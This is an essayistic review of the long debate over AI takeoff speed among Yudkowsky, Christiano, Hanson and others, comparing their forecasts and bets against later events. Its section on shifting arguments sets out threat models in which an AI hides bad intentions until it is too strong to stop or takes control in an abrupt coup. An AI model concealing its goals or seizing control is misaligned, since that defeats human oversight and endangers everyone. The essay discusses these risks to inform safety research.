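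Shulman had a possible answer. He said that among people, the correlation between IQ and success at work may be 0.6 or more for a scientist or doctor and only about 0.2 for simple manual work. An animal without hands, or one that lives on grass, probably gains even less from being clever. If so, larger brains may have failed to evolve because they brought too little benefit, not because they wouldn't have worked.

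Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less on this point than they seemed to. Christiano admitted that by "size" he partly meant improvements in the brain's algorithms that tend to accompany growth. Yudkowsky thought that 95 percent of what made human brains scale so well was already present in the last ancestor we share with chimpanzees. They still disagreed about how much the last few changes had added.

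### Extending trends or modelling causes

Christiano forecast mostly by extending trends. He said the best quick way to judge a forecast is to check whether it extrapolates a trend and how far ahead it extends. Yudkowsky thought a trend is only the visible result of some process and can mislead people as soon as the process changes, so he preferred to reason from a model of the cause, as he had in 2013.

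They tested this on the forecasts of the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to reach the same power by 2030. Yudkowsky remembered this as a correct forecast about chips and a failed forecast of human-level AI around 2010. Christiano found the passage and argued that Moravec had meant roughly 2030, which would make him one of the most accurate forecasters of his time. MIRI notes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, also argued that Moravec's predictions look good in hindsight.

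Yudkowsky objected that the book contains two dates, and that people now choose the one that turned out better. The later date does look good in 2026. But a reader in 1988 could not have known from the hardware trend whether to wait for the supercomputer or the personal computer, and the two dates were 20 years apart.

Christiano measured AI progress at Go in "stones", the head start a stronger player gives a weaker one. Yudkowsky wondered whether this measure, too, had been picked after the fact to make the progress look regular. Christiano answered that his graph dated from before AlphaGo.

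Yudkowsky also doubted that investors see far enough ahead to make progress smooth. That week, share prices were falling because Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, was in trouble, and he had read about its troubles several weeks earlier. If even heavily traded markets react late, he saw no reason to expect well-timed investment in AI. The example was weak because the market had dropped by 1.5 percent in a few days, which Yudkowsky conceded was close to noise. Covid-19, which he also mentioned, was a better example. American share prices reached a record in February 2020 and then fell by about a third in less than five weeks.

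The argument continued in the comments on Alexander's summary of the debate. Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a test of how well a program predicts text. Gwern replied that such trends continue only because somebody finds the next method in time. Yudkowsky called gradualism a shell game, in which people point to smooth lines while the important abilities jump. Christiano answered that he would happily forecast important things as well, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and that Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he disliked those.

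Christiano had already sketched one such forecast, in which revenue from Codex might quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually, which comes to at most about $320 million by 2026. The AI Futures Project reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Claude Code is a different product, and Christiano offered his numbers only as an illustration. Still, coding assistants did become useful gradually, as he expected, but revenue grew much faster than in his sketch.

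Yudkowsky didn't offer a competing curve. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano thought that someone who predicts so little can't claim afterwards that events proved him right. A LessWrong commenter defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that you can't derive the half-life of tritium from the conservation of energy, and nobody considers that a flaw in the law. The defence is sound, but the conservation of energy has passed many other tests. The most distinctive predictions of Yudkowsky's model were about the last stage before AGI, when a test would come too late to be of much use.

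Yudkowsky and Christiano also had trouble pinning down their disagreement about the design of AI systems. Yudkowsky expected that a system like GPT-3 would need at least one large design change before it really understood things. Christiano expected larger models with modest adjustments to be enough. To clarify what counted as large, Christiano listed possible changes and Yudkowsky rated them. By those ratings, researchers were already making more than one large change a year, so Yudkowsky's expectation ruled out very little. Yudkowsky explained that big changes are easy to try but seldom bring big improvements.

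Christiano thought that one innovation might improve performance on a given task as much as a tenfold increase in model size, and that even the transformer had been only about three times as efficient as a well-tuned LSTM, the older design. A commenter disagreed, citing measurements in which LSTMs fell further behind as the models grew, and doubted that anyone could have trained an LSTM the size of GPT-3. If the commenter is right, a new design can seem like a modest gain at first but prove indispensable a few years later, when developers build much larger models.

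## Which predictions did the two sides commit to, and how have they fared?

During the 2021 conversations, Christiano repeatedly offered to bet on anything Yudkowsky chose. They made one proper bet, on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky won it. The outcomes of their looser forecasts about investment, coding, translation and Nvidia favour Christiano on the whole, though he was badly wrong about Nvidia.

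### Why bets were hard to find

The two views differ most about the period just before AGI. Yudkowsky told Christiano that his more confident claims concerned what happens after AI starts to rise "out of the metaphorical atmosphere". Before that, he expected turbulence and ruled out little. Christiano asked whether it would surprise him if AI were a pretty big deal in ten years but nobody had built AGI. Yudkowsky said it would surprise him only mildly, because developers might have made a lot of useful things in areas with plenty of data. A year of steady progress is therefore only weak evidence for Christiano's view, since it is also compatible with Yudkowsky's.

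They also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he would have something to lose. Christiano later wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that they had found no clean disagreement of this kind that would resolve "before the end of days". In the comments, Yudkowsky listed three things that seemed likelier in Christiano's world than in his own:

- ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year
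- a company spending $10 trillion to train one model
- the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends

Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much either, and he expected $10 trillion training runs only after people had faced the main danger from AI. He offered odds on economic growth, giving a more than 25 percent chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of real growth above 10 percent before 2045. But Yudkowsky could collect early on a bet only if the end of the world was visibly close.

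Income is easier to measure than usefulness, but Yudkowsky and Christiano found a problem with betting on income too. If several companies sell similar coding tools, competition may push prices close to cost. The tools could then become far more valuable to programmers while the companies' earnings hardly changed.

### EfficientZero

In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought a new result might already have settled the matter. EfficientZero, a program by a group outside DeepMind, had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play, while DeepMind had trained its own program, MuZero, on 200 million. Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) argued about the result for two days. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view", because he considered MuZero's line of research the most AGI-like and DeepMind had put a lot of work into that research.

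MuZero had trained on 2,000 times as many frames as EfficientZero, but it had also reached higher scores. Rohin Shah noted that EfficientZero scored 2.7 to 2.8 times as well as the previous best method when both had the same small amount of practice. Yudkowsky answered that a ratio of scores was nearly meaningless, and asked how much more practice the older method would need to catch up. The paper's first author told him the team had not measured this systematically. Gwern estimated from a graph in the paper that MuZero would need about four times as much practice to catch up.

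Christiano found a fourfold gain unremarkable. He guessed that the best methods had improved fourfold and then twofold in the two preceding years. A small academic group, not MuZero, had held the record for learning from so little play, and EfficientZero roughly combined that group's way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of searching ahead. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had worked hard on the same problem and failed, in which case he would have given an outside group only a 10 to 20 percent chance of such a large improvement. But Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher in the chat, heard from a friend at DeepMind that the company had tried the main idea before it was interested in learning from little data, and had then ignored it for a while. DeepMind also published similar results just after the discussion.

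Holden Karnofsky asked why the argument had not stopped after Gwern's estimate. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have, since a fourfold gain over two years is normal for software. Later that month he conceded that Christiano had won "a Bayes point", because Yudkowsky's model had allowed for a big leap, Christiano's implied it shouldn't happen, and it mostly hadn't. He added that even jerky progress looks smooth most of the time, so if progress really was jerky, Christiano would gain a little credit in most weeks and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two.

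This is a reasonable test, but it may miss the kind of jump that worried Yudkowsky most. When Karnofsky pressed him on how a takeoff might start, he described a technique that seems to improve training by only 20 percent. Another laboratory then adapts it, and it makes an important ability, such as learning continuously from experience, work for the first time. On a benchmark, that would look like an ordinary year's progress. A long run of modest gains is therefore weaker evidence against a single decisive jump than against frequent jumps.

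Christiano was more specific about what would count against him: a big AI application that came from a clever insight in a field where few people were working. If the Atari method had turned out to be the crucial ingredient for useful robots, he would have been "actually for real surprised". He also predicted that whatever line of research led to transformative AI would have more work behind it than language models had in 2021. The leading AI systems of 2026 easily meet that condition, but they confirm the prediction only if AGI comes from the same line of research.

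### The olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students in which about one in twelve contestants wins gold. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 contests would be able to win gold at that contest. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. He had been thinking of the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build such an AI, but he objected to its requirement that developers release the system openly beforehand. He stood by his figure as the chance that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025.

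Christiano separately gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, but problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Yudkowsky did not give a probability for this prediction.

They scored the bet by comparing the probabilities they had given to what happened, in bits:

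- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits.

One bit of evidence for Yudkowsky would double the weight an observer gives him relative to Christiano, while 0.13 bits for Christiano would raise his relative weight by about 10 percent. A commenter thought a doubling was far too much, since neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano agreed it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much.

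The first near miss came in 2024, when two specialised DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, one short of gold. However, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems ran for two to three days. The systems solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but they failed to solve problem 3. Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

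On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). According to his announcement, the model scored 35 points out of 42, solving problems 1 to 5 and producing no solution to problem 6 (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). It had the same time limits as the students, used no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI had three former medallists grade each proof.

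Two days later, DeepMind reported the same score for a version of Gemini, also within the time limit. According to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), the olympiad's coordinators graded the answers but did not check the system that produced them. Willison noted that Gemini had solved the same five problems as OpenAI's model. The gold threshold that year was 35.

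Christiano confirmed that he had lost, so Yudkowsky gained his one bit. Neither company's model solved problem 6, which counted as the hardest in 2025, so the event Christiano had given a 4 percent chance did not happen. He had been right to treat it as a separate question from the one he lost on.

He had also thought that he might lose because, with four contests, there was a good chance that one would have unusually easy problems. A commenter on OpenAI's announcement cited difficulty ratings under which 2025 was the first contest in 20 years with five problems that easy. The easy problems therefore helped, although the near miss in 2024 suggests that AI was close to gold anyway.

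In another respect, the result was more impressive than readers had expected in 2022, because both companies used general language models. A judge at a harder contest had predicted that a collection of specialised solvers might win gold by working through the geometry and the more mechanical algebra. In 2021, Wei had forecast that AI would score only 30 percent on the much easier MATH benchmark by July 2025, and had thought everyone else too optimistic.

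Before the result, Christiano wrote that losing the bet would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40 percent, and that his probability of a hard takeoff might rise from 30 percent to 50 percent. He reasoned that an early gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and social factors, rather than slow, smooth scaling, limit the speed of takeoff. He didn't think it would be much evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

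Both men could find support in how the IMO medal was won. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three people at OpenAI did it in a two-month sprint. Yudkowsky expects small teams to make sudden advances like this. But the team built on general methods that OpenAI had already paid for, and the field had become more crowded by 2025, with a rival getting the same score that week. Christiano expects this when several rich companies pursue the same goal.

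### Investment, coding and Nvidia

In the September 2021 chat, Christiano predicted that investment in AI would rise rapidly. He estimated spending at the time at about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected investment to reach trillions before takeoff, with revenue probably in the trillions as well. He said things would be getting crazy once Google was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, manufacturers were massively expanding chip production, and buyers were bidding up the price of everything needed to make computers. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he expected regulation to keep most AI from earning enough to justify such spending.

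Events have moved a long way towards what Christiano predicted. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported capital spending of about $91 billion for 2025 and told investors to expect $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. With the plans that Amazon and Meta announced in the same weeks, the 2026 total came to about $500 billion. Much of the money is for data centres that run AI products rather than for automating research, so Christiano's condition for Google is not yet met. But he had expected such inputs as memory chips to become more expensive, and their prices rose sharply from late 2025 as AI companies bought up the supply.

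On coding, Christiano predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming a great deal before AI became dangerous. Yudkowsky expected Codex to show "various jumps in its capability" and to attract imitators. Anthropic's published scores for its models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, rose from 49 percent in October 2024 to 62 in February 2025, 73 in May, 77 in September and 81 in November. That looks like Christiano's prediction, though the gains had to shrink as the scores approached 100 percent. He had said that the size of each step would depend on when companies released their models.

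Income from AI coding tools fits Christiano's prediction less well. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a product's income jumping sharply, he would choose a lightly regulated one such as Codex. Claude Code's income growth in its first nine months was much closer to such a jump than to the yearly doubling Christiano had sketched. But programmers were already paying for other AI coding tools, so the whole industry's income rose more evenly than Claude Code's.

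Christiano's clearest failed prediction was that shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, would do worse than those of other companies that benefit from AI. He thought Nvidia sold its chips at about ten times their cost and could not keep doing so, because Google and others would catch up. He agreed to use TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, for comparison, and said he had made a similar bet the year before and lost.

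He was narrowly right over the next twelve months, when Nvidia's shares fell by about 40 percent and TSMC's by about a third, but very wrong after that. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares were worth about eight times as much as on the day of the conversation, and TSMC's about two and a half times. Nvidia's annual reports show that its revenue rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2022 to about $216 billion in the year to January 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 65 to 71 percent.

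Yudkowsky made no prediction about Nvidia, so he gets no credit for Christiano's mistake. But he had remarked that a lead like Nvidia's seemed not to fit Christiano's view, in which heavy investment lets rivals catch up. Google's chips have since become a serious alternative, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of them. Still, Nvidia kept a large lead in AI chips for years after the value of that lead was widely known.

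### Forecasts for 2024

Christiano and Yudkowsky also tried ordinary forecasting. Yudkowsky asked whether, in 2024, he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through machine translation. Christiano's median forecast was that software would translate about as well as a fairly good bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He thought voice translation would probably exist too, but with more delay, and that standard video calls would not include it. He expected Google to have a reasonably large lead and translation of that quality to cost about one cent per word.

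Christiano was roughly right about quality. He was also right, with a few months to spare, about spoken translation in video calls, which Google added in May 2025. His price estimate was far too high, since by August 2024 translating a word with OpenAI's GPT-4o cost several hundred times less than a cent. Google did not have the lead he expected, because general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic were also among the best translators. Yudkowsky gave no probabilities, but after looking at GPT-3 he suspected that what it had already learned would be enough for very good translation if someone found out how to use it. This was a good insight, and Christiano's description of the method, a big language model with further training on translation, was also close.

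Christiano gave Tesla one chance in three of having full self-driving in 2024. If Tesla failed, he gave Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, a 10 percent chance of operating in about half of the big American cities. Tesla's cars still needed a driver's supervision at the end of 2024, and Waymo offered driverless rides to the public in only a few cities. Christiano's numbers imply a 60 percent chance that neither would happen (2/3 × 0.9). These forecasts show that he could make sensible predictions about AI products, but they hardly test his view against Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky did not commit to different forecasts.

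### The argument from revenue

In 2023 Christiano argued on LessWrong that people who expected a fast takeoff were overlooking evidence against their view. On the slow view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view they earn less, but its supporters don't say how much less. Christiano suggested spreading their probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million to $10 trillion, a range of six tenfold steps. Each time revenue passes one of these steps without explosive growth, the fast view loses a sixth of its original probability, while supporters of the slow view expected revenue to get that far.

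| Annual AI revenue passes | Share of the fast view's range ruled out | Odds of slow takeoff multiply by | A 50% chance of slow takeoff becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 | 60% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 67% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 | 75% |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 86% |

Christiano guessed that these systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and expected them to earn $10 billion within two or three years. Revenue grew faster than that. OpenAI reported annualised revenue of $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, and Anthropic reported a rate of $14 billion in February 2026. The latest figures from the two companies add up to at least $34 billion, and a total of $34 billion multiplies the odds by about 2.4.

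The commenter who made the tritium comparison was answering this argument. They thought language models weren't an early form of AGI, so the models' income was no evidence about takeoff. They also thought it had always been obvious that ordinary AI could earn $1 billion a year, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion. If the fast view's range starts at $1 billion instead of $10 million, passing $1 billion is no evidence, and passing $100 billion multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 3.

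Christiano replied that it had not been obvious in advance that a model trained to imitate text could write useful code or handle customer support. He asked anyone who expected revenue from such systems to level off to say where, and why $1 trillion would be possible but $10 trillion would not. This is a good challenge, because a theory of takeoff has to assume something about how much weaker AI can do. The takeoff would still be slow if language models transformed the economy without being AGI.

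Another reader pointed out that people who are very confident of a fast takeoff needn't change their minds much over a factor of two. Christiano agreed that they could still think a fast takeoff more likely, but noted that ten such factors would lower someone's confidence from 99.9 percent to 50, so they can't keep ignoring them. He also accepted that his argument can only favour his own side until a fast takeoff happens, just as someone who says the world could end at any moment loses a little credibility each day it doesn't.

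### Was smooth progress ever in dispute?

Some people on the fast side think most of this evidence is irrelevant. One LessWrong writer said nobody had expected sudden change until AI could do AI research and improve itself. The writer was mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been so far, but still offered to bet at two to one against a slow takeoff on Christiano's doubling test. AI's abilities were growing much faster than its economic value, and the writer expected automated research to widen the gap.

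The objection is right about the main question, since nobody has yet seen how a self-improving AI behaves. But the two sides also partly disagreed about whether progress would be smooth before AI could improve itself. In 2017 Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero to argue that AI could leap ahead even without improving itself, and in 2021 he thought EfficientZero might be such a leap and so refute Christiano. A former MIRI employee remembered Yudkowsky making a much stronger claim in earlier years, that AI would go from almost no intellectual ability to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. That claim has failed, because AI systems have now done useful intellectual work for several years.

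On the remaining dispute, Christiano predicted in the September transcript that AI would automate AI research gradually, before the end of the world. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all the research sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world, but he did not want to commit to that before he understood what Christiano meant. METR's assessment of Anthropic fits a gradual start to this automation, but people still do part of the research.

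## Who changed their mind, and why?

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hanson all revised or restated their forecasts between 2008 and 2026, but none of them adopted another's view. Yudkowsky decided that AI could advance very quickly without improving itself. Christiano came to think that a fast takeoff, as defined by his own doubling test, was more likely, but that a sudden jump was less likely. Hanson's view hardly changed. Some of their readers changed sides, while others only seemed to because the meanings of "fast" and "slow" had changed.

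### Yudkowsky

*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* records a chat Yudkowsky had with mostly anonymous guests in early September 2021. He said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own position had been in their debate. He was unpleasantly surprised that such simple systems could generalise, and that they improved so fast with more computing power. He could now imagine AI passing the human level before any foom began. He also found it more plausible that AI would then stay for a while at levels that were interesting but not superintelligent, though he wasn't sure this would help anyone.

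That last change brought him slightly closer to Christiano's view. In a conversation published by Ngo and Yudkowsky, he credited the change to AlphaZero and deep learning rather than to Christiano.

He also explained why he had missed the possibility in 2008. The audience had taken Hanson's objections very seriously, so he had concentrated on how Hanson might be right and how to persuade people. He hadn't given enough thought to the chance that AI would advance faster than he himself expected. He had changed his forecast for the period before a foom, but he still held that a sufficiently smart AI will foom if people lose control of it.

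Yudkowsky gives himself a little too much credit in his account of the surprise. The simplicity of the new systems did support his view over Hanson's, but the importance of computing power supported Hanson's. A LessWrong commenter thought it misleading to place deep learning on a line between the two men's views, because it had contradicted both in different ways.

In late 2021 Yudkowsky gave Christiano a little credit. He posted a result that struck him as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer", as Christiano and Yudkowsky record, and he later conceded a point about EfficientZero.

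None of this made him expect a gradual takeoff. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, 43 numbered points about why building AGI would by default kill everyone, in which he still expected a sharp gain in capabilities. He argued in one point that a highly intelligent system operates under very different conditions from a less intelligent one, with new options open to it, so safety methods that worked earlier may fail. *Continuity Assumptions* lists 13 of the 43 points in which a discontinuity is all or a large part of the difficulty.

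Yudkowsky has also argued that takeoff speed hardly matters, according to a commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*. He reportedly reasoned that humanity gets only one try at preventing an AI takeover, so a gradual approach to superintelligence has little value. The commenter disagreed because people could use each generation of AI to help control the next. If the commenter reports him correctly, Yudkowsky's case for danger no longer depends on a sudden jump, but that wouldn't mean he had come to expect a slow takeoff.

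### Christiano

Christiano's changes of mind are easier to follow because he gave probabilities for the doubling test. The table separates a fast result on that test from the more extreme jump Yudkowsky had in mind.

| Date | Fast takeoff on the doubling test | More extreme jump | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 30% | not given | Christiano, looking back in 2023 |
| 2021 | about 30% | 10–20% | Christiano's own comment |
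| 2023 | 40–50% | below 10% | Christiano's own comment |
| 2026 | at most 60% | not given | Kokotajlo's report of a conversation |

According to a 2026 LessWrong post by Kokotajlo, Christiano had told him a few days earlier that he now gave a slow takeoff only a 40 percent chance. The other 60 percent may include futures in which output never doubles in a single year, as well as fast takeoff. In 2021 Christiano had given several such unusual outcomes a 10 to 20 percent chance each, including no singularity and a single power that halts economic growth.

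He also described the extreme jump slightly differently each time. In 2021 he meant "the kind of crazier world Eliezer imagines". In 2023 he meant scenarios like one that Rob Bensinger had compared to the invention of teleportation, and he said his probability for these had continued to fall. Even so, his two probabilities moved in opposite directions, because the fast takeoffs he still expected were mostly borderline ones.

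Christiano also corrected his account of how the boundary compared with history. In 2021 he first described it as faster than any plausible historical precedent. After someone pointed out the two early precedents that AI Impacts had found, he admitted that he had been wrong, though he suspected that better data would make those accelerations look milder. He then compared a fast takeoff to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. His forecast stayed at 30 percent.

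One likely reason for the later rise is that AGI came to seem closer, which leaves less time for a four-year doubling. In 2021 Kokotajlo worked through an example in which AGI arrives in 2030 and output is already doubling in 2029. Output would then also have to double between 2025 and 2028, and growth should already have been picking up when he wrote. He recalled Christiano saying that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff. World growth is still ordinary in late 2026, so Kokotajlo's schedule is no longer realistic. Someone who comes to expect AGI sooner may therefore have to switch from expecting a slow takeoff to expecting a fast one, even if their view of how AI improves stays the same.

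Christiano still thought in 2023 that transformative AI was most likely to arrive in the 2030s. He had said that losing the olympiad bet would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, and he lost it in 2025.

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 19 June 2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, lists 19 points of agreement and a longer list of disagreements. Christiano agreed that once AI had a large impact on the world, it would make the world unrecognisable within years rather than decades, with a real chance that this would take only months. He also thought there was a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup. He expected AI to go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. Someone who associates "slow takeoff" with safety could easily mistake these views for Yudkowsky's.

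The disagreements were mostly about what comes first. Christiano did not think the ability to improve itself was a crucial threshold for an AI, because he expected AIs to get better at research gradually. He expected that by the time they could double the pace of AI research, they could also greatly speed up safety research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he called Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds much less plausible than Yudkowsky's claims about takeoff speeds, which he also thought were probably wrong.

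Christiano became more pessimistic about whether humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very large stakes. He had been "50-50" on this in 2019, and the response to Covid-19 lowered his confidence. This matters a great deal in a slow takeoff, because extra years of warning are less useful if governments are likely to waste them.

### Hanson

Hanson's clearest concession was about Cyc, a hand-entered database he had considered promising. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, by 2011 he accepted that Cyc might contain too little information or store it in the wrong format. He did not change his mind about a local foom.

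In *Foom update* (2022), Hanson argued that people had usually waited for concrete examples of a powerful new thing before working out how to control it. He repeated the argument in *AI risk again* in March 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed many of the people he followed online. He expected the world economy to enter a transition of about a decade at some point in the next few centuries, after which output might double every few months or faster, instead of every 15 years. He thought a decade would be plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal AIs that did not do what their owners wanted.

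He agreed that a foom was logically possible but thought it "crazy far" from anything people had experienced. A few days later he added that a language model could match or beat human performance and still be unable to foom. It would also have to be very good at designing and testing new kinds of AI, and even that might not be enough. In another essay that spring he gave the feared scenario much less than a 1 percent chance, close to his figure from 2008. The later scenario also requires the AI's goals to change radically, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but there is no sign that fifteen years of deep learning had made him more worried about a foom.

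Many companies have built strong models, which is consistent with his doubt that one project would leave everyone else behind. His timeline of the "next few centuries" looks much less plausible now that AI is advancing so quickly.

### Kokotajlo, Shah and others

Kokotajlo moved towards the fast takeoff view while Christiano's influence was growing. In 2019 he accepted a gradual takeoff but argued that one project might still come to dominate. By late 2021 he described his position as pretty similar to Yudkowsky's, partly because Yudkowsky had influenced him and partly because he had reached similar conclusions himself.

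Kokotajlo based this on a disagreement about when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra had estimated how much more computing power developers would need to train it with existing ideas. Kokotajlo thought it considerably more likely than Christiano did that an increase of up to a millionfold would be enough. If so, companies were missing an enormous opportunity, which hardly fits the idea that investors will pay for each useful step in advance. He wrote that Cotra and Christiano had mostly responded to this tension by doubting that AGI was less than ten years away, while he had mostly doubted that takeoff would be slow.

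Kokotajlo also thought that everyone in the dispute, himself included, spent too much time swapping historical comparisons and too little modelling how AI would develop. His own attempt to write out a detailed future, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had so far made a fast takeoff seem likelier to him. In 2026 he nevertheless judged that Christiano had predicted events somewhat better than Yudkowsky, though not by a huge margin.

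Rohin Shah wrote that he had started from ignorance and that Katja Grace's 2018 review had moved him "quite strongly towards continuous takeoff". Grace had introduced the review by saying that she didn't yet find any of the arguments for a jump compelling. By 2020, her group's historical research had moved her slightly towards the view that there would be a jump.

Ngo changed his views only a little. He moved slightly towards fast takeoff in 2020, but in September 2021 he still thought parts of Christiano's case were strong. Later in his conversation with Yudkowsky that month, he said he had become much less confident about how much they really disagreed, at least about how AI would think.

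Cotra's clearest change of mind has been about pace. In March 2026, she admitted that she had underestimated AI's abilities. That makes short timelines more plausible, which matters for the doubling test, but progress can be steady and still be faster than people expect.

### Did the wider community change its mind?

Grace's 2018 review and Christiano's essay from about the same time changed several minds. One reader of Christiano's essay moved towards expecting a continuous takeoff, mainly because of the section on humans and chimpanzees. A later commenter thought the essay had significantly shifted many people's opinions.

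At least one reader lowered their probability of a continuous takeoff after reading an essay by Christiano. They already knew his basic view and had expected a careful essay from him to be more convincing. Christiano replied that people who already know his views should move away from them about half the time when they hear his arguments, because otherwise they could have predicted the direction of their change and made it beforehand.

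Some readers had mainly learned what Christiano meant by slow takeoff. One had associated it with the idea that existing institutions would cope, so nobody needed to worry. The reader who credited the chimpanzee section had also thought that people who expected a slow takeoff underestimated how powerful AI could become. A slow takeoff is easier to accept once the term allows for explosive growth and serious danger.

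Other people moved towards Yudkowsky. One LessWrong commenter recalled taking AlphaGo as strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. Another replied that the idea of a "secret sauce" was looking worse and worse, and so was Yudkowsky's claim that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap below them. AI had often passed through the human range within years, but the second commenter thought this didn't address the claim, which was about the relative size of the two gaps.

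Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, argued that the public case for worrying about AI had changed. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a sudden jump does three jobs:

- It lets one system get far enough ahead to take control.
- It prevents people from solving the problem by trial and error.
- It makes it easier for an AI to hide bad intentions until it is too strong to stop, because no weaker AI has already tried and failed.

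Adamczewski wrote that Christiano and Grace had dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities but kept the worry about AIs' goals. In their version, companies use AIs throughout the economy before anyone knows how to make them share human values, and human values gradually lose influence over the future. This argument requires AIs in general to be far ahead of people, but doesn't require the best AI to be far ahead of the second best. Other writers had moved on to different risks, such as misuse and war between great powers. Adamczewski thought these newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's, and that it was often unclear which one motivated a given person.

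A summary drafted for an AI safety newsletter raised a question about the gradual version: why wouldn't people fix the problem while the AIs were still weak? Its author answered that even a weak AI might be useful enough for people to keep using it despite the problem, and that the problem might be hard to fix.

Sammy Martin, who modelled continuous takeoff in 2020, did not accept that the arguments had shifted so much. He thought people had only become less confident in a jump. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay noted that many people who worried about a jump had never thought it probable. They might give it well under a 50 percent chance and still think it worth preparing for. A lower probability would affect how they divided their effort more than why they were concerned.

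Another commenter thought the change was in who counted as a member of the group, not in what its members believed. In 2010 some people must already have thought the main danger was bad people using AI, but few others counted them as part of the AI safety community, as they did by 2019. Newcomers can also change a group's overall view without anyone changing their mind. One writer recalled in a 2026 LessWrong essay that many younger people outside the San Francisco Bay Area first saw all the arguments for doom in one place in 2022. These people had no earlier opinion to abandon.

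These reports show that the 2018 arguments persuaded some thoughtful people, but not how many. Readers who were unmoved had little reason to comment, and some of the favourable comments were nominations for a collection of the year's best posts, which people seldom write for posts that didn't affect them. Nobody asked the same people for their probabilities before and after 2018, so we can't tell from the comments who changed their mind and who was new to the debate.

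### Was a takeoff in days ever the prediction?

That 2026 essay reviewed *AGI Ruin* point by point and reopened an older dispute. Its author still agreed with most of the 43 points but ended up much less impressed with Yudkowsky and more impressed with Christiano. One reason was Christiano's 2022 forecast that developers would train AIs on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, at first with many people involved. The reviewer thought this described the AI of 2026 well, and complained that Yudkowsky used words like "powerful" so loosely that it was hard to tell which systems he meant.

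Yudkowsky often defends himself by saying that you can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. The reviewer answered that Yudkowsky was surrounded by people who had predicted the path pretty precisely. Kokotajlo objected that this meant basically just Christiano, who had made mistakes too. Shah replied that he and others had agreed with Christiano's predictions at the time, though he hadn't thought of all the arguments himself. Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that it was basically just Christiano, but maintained that nobody had predicted the path that precisely. The reviewer changed the sentence to say that some of the people Yudkowsky argued with had predicted the path pretty precisely.

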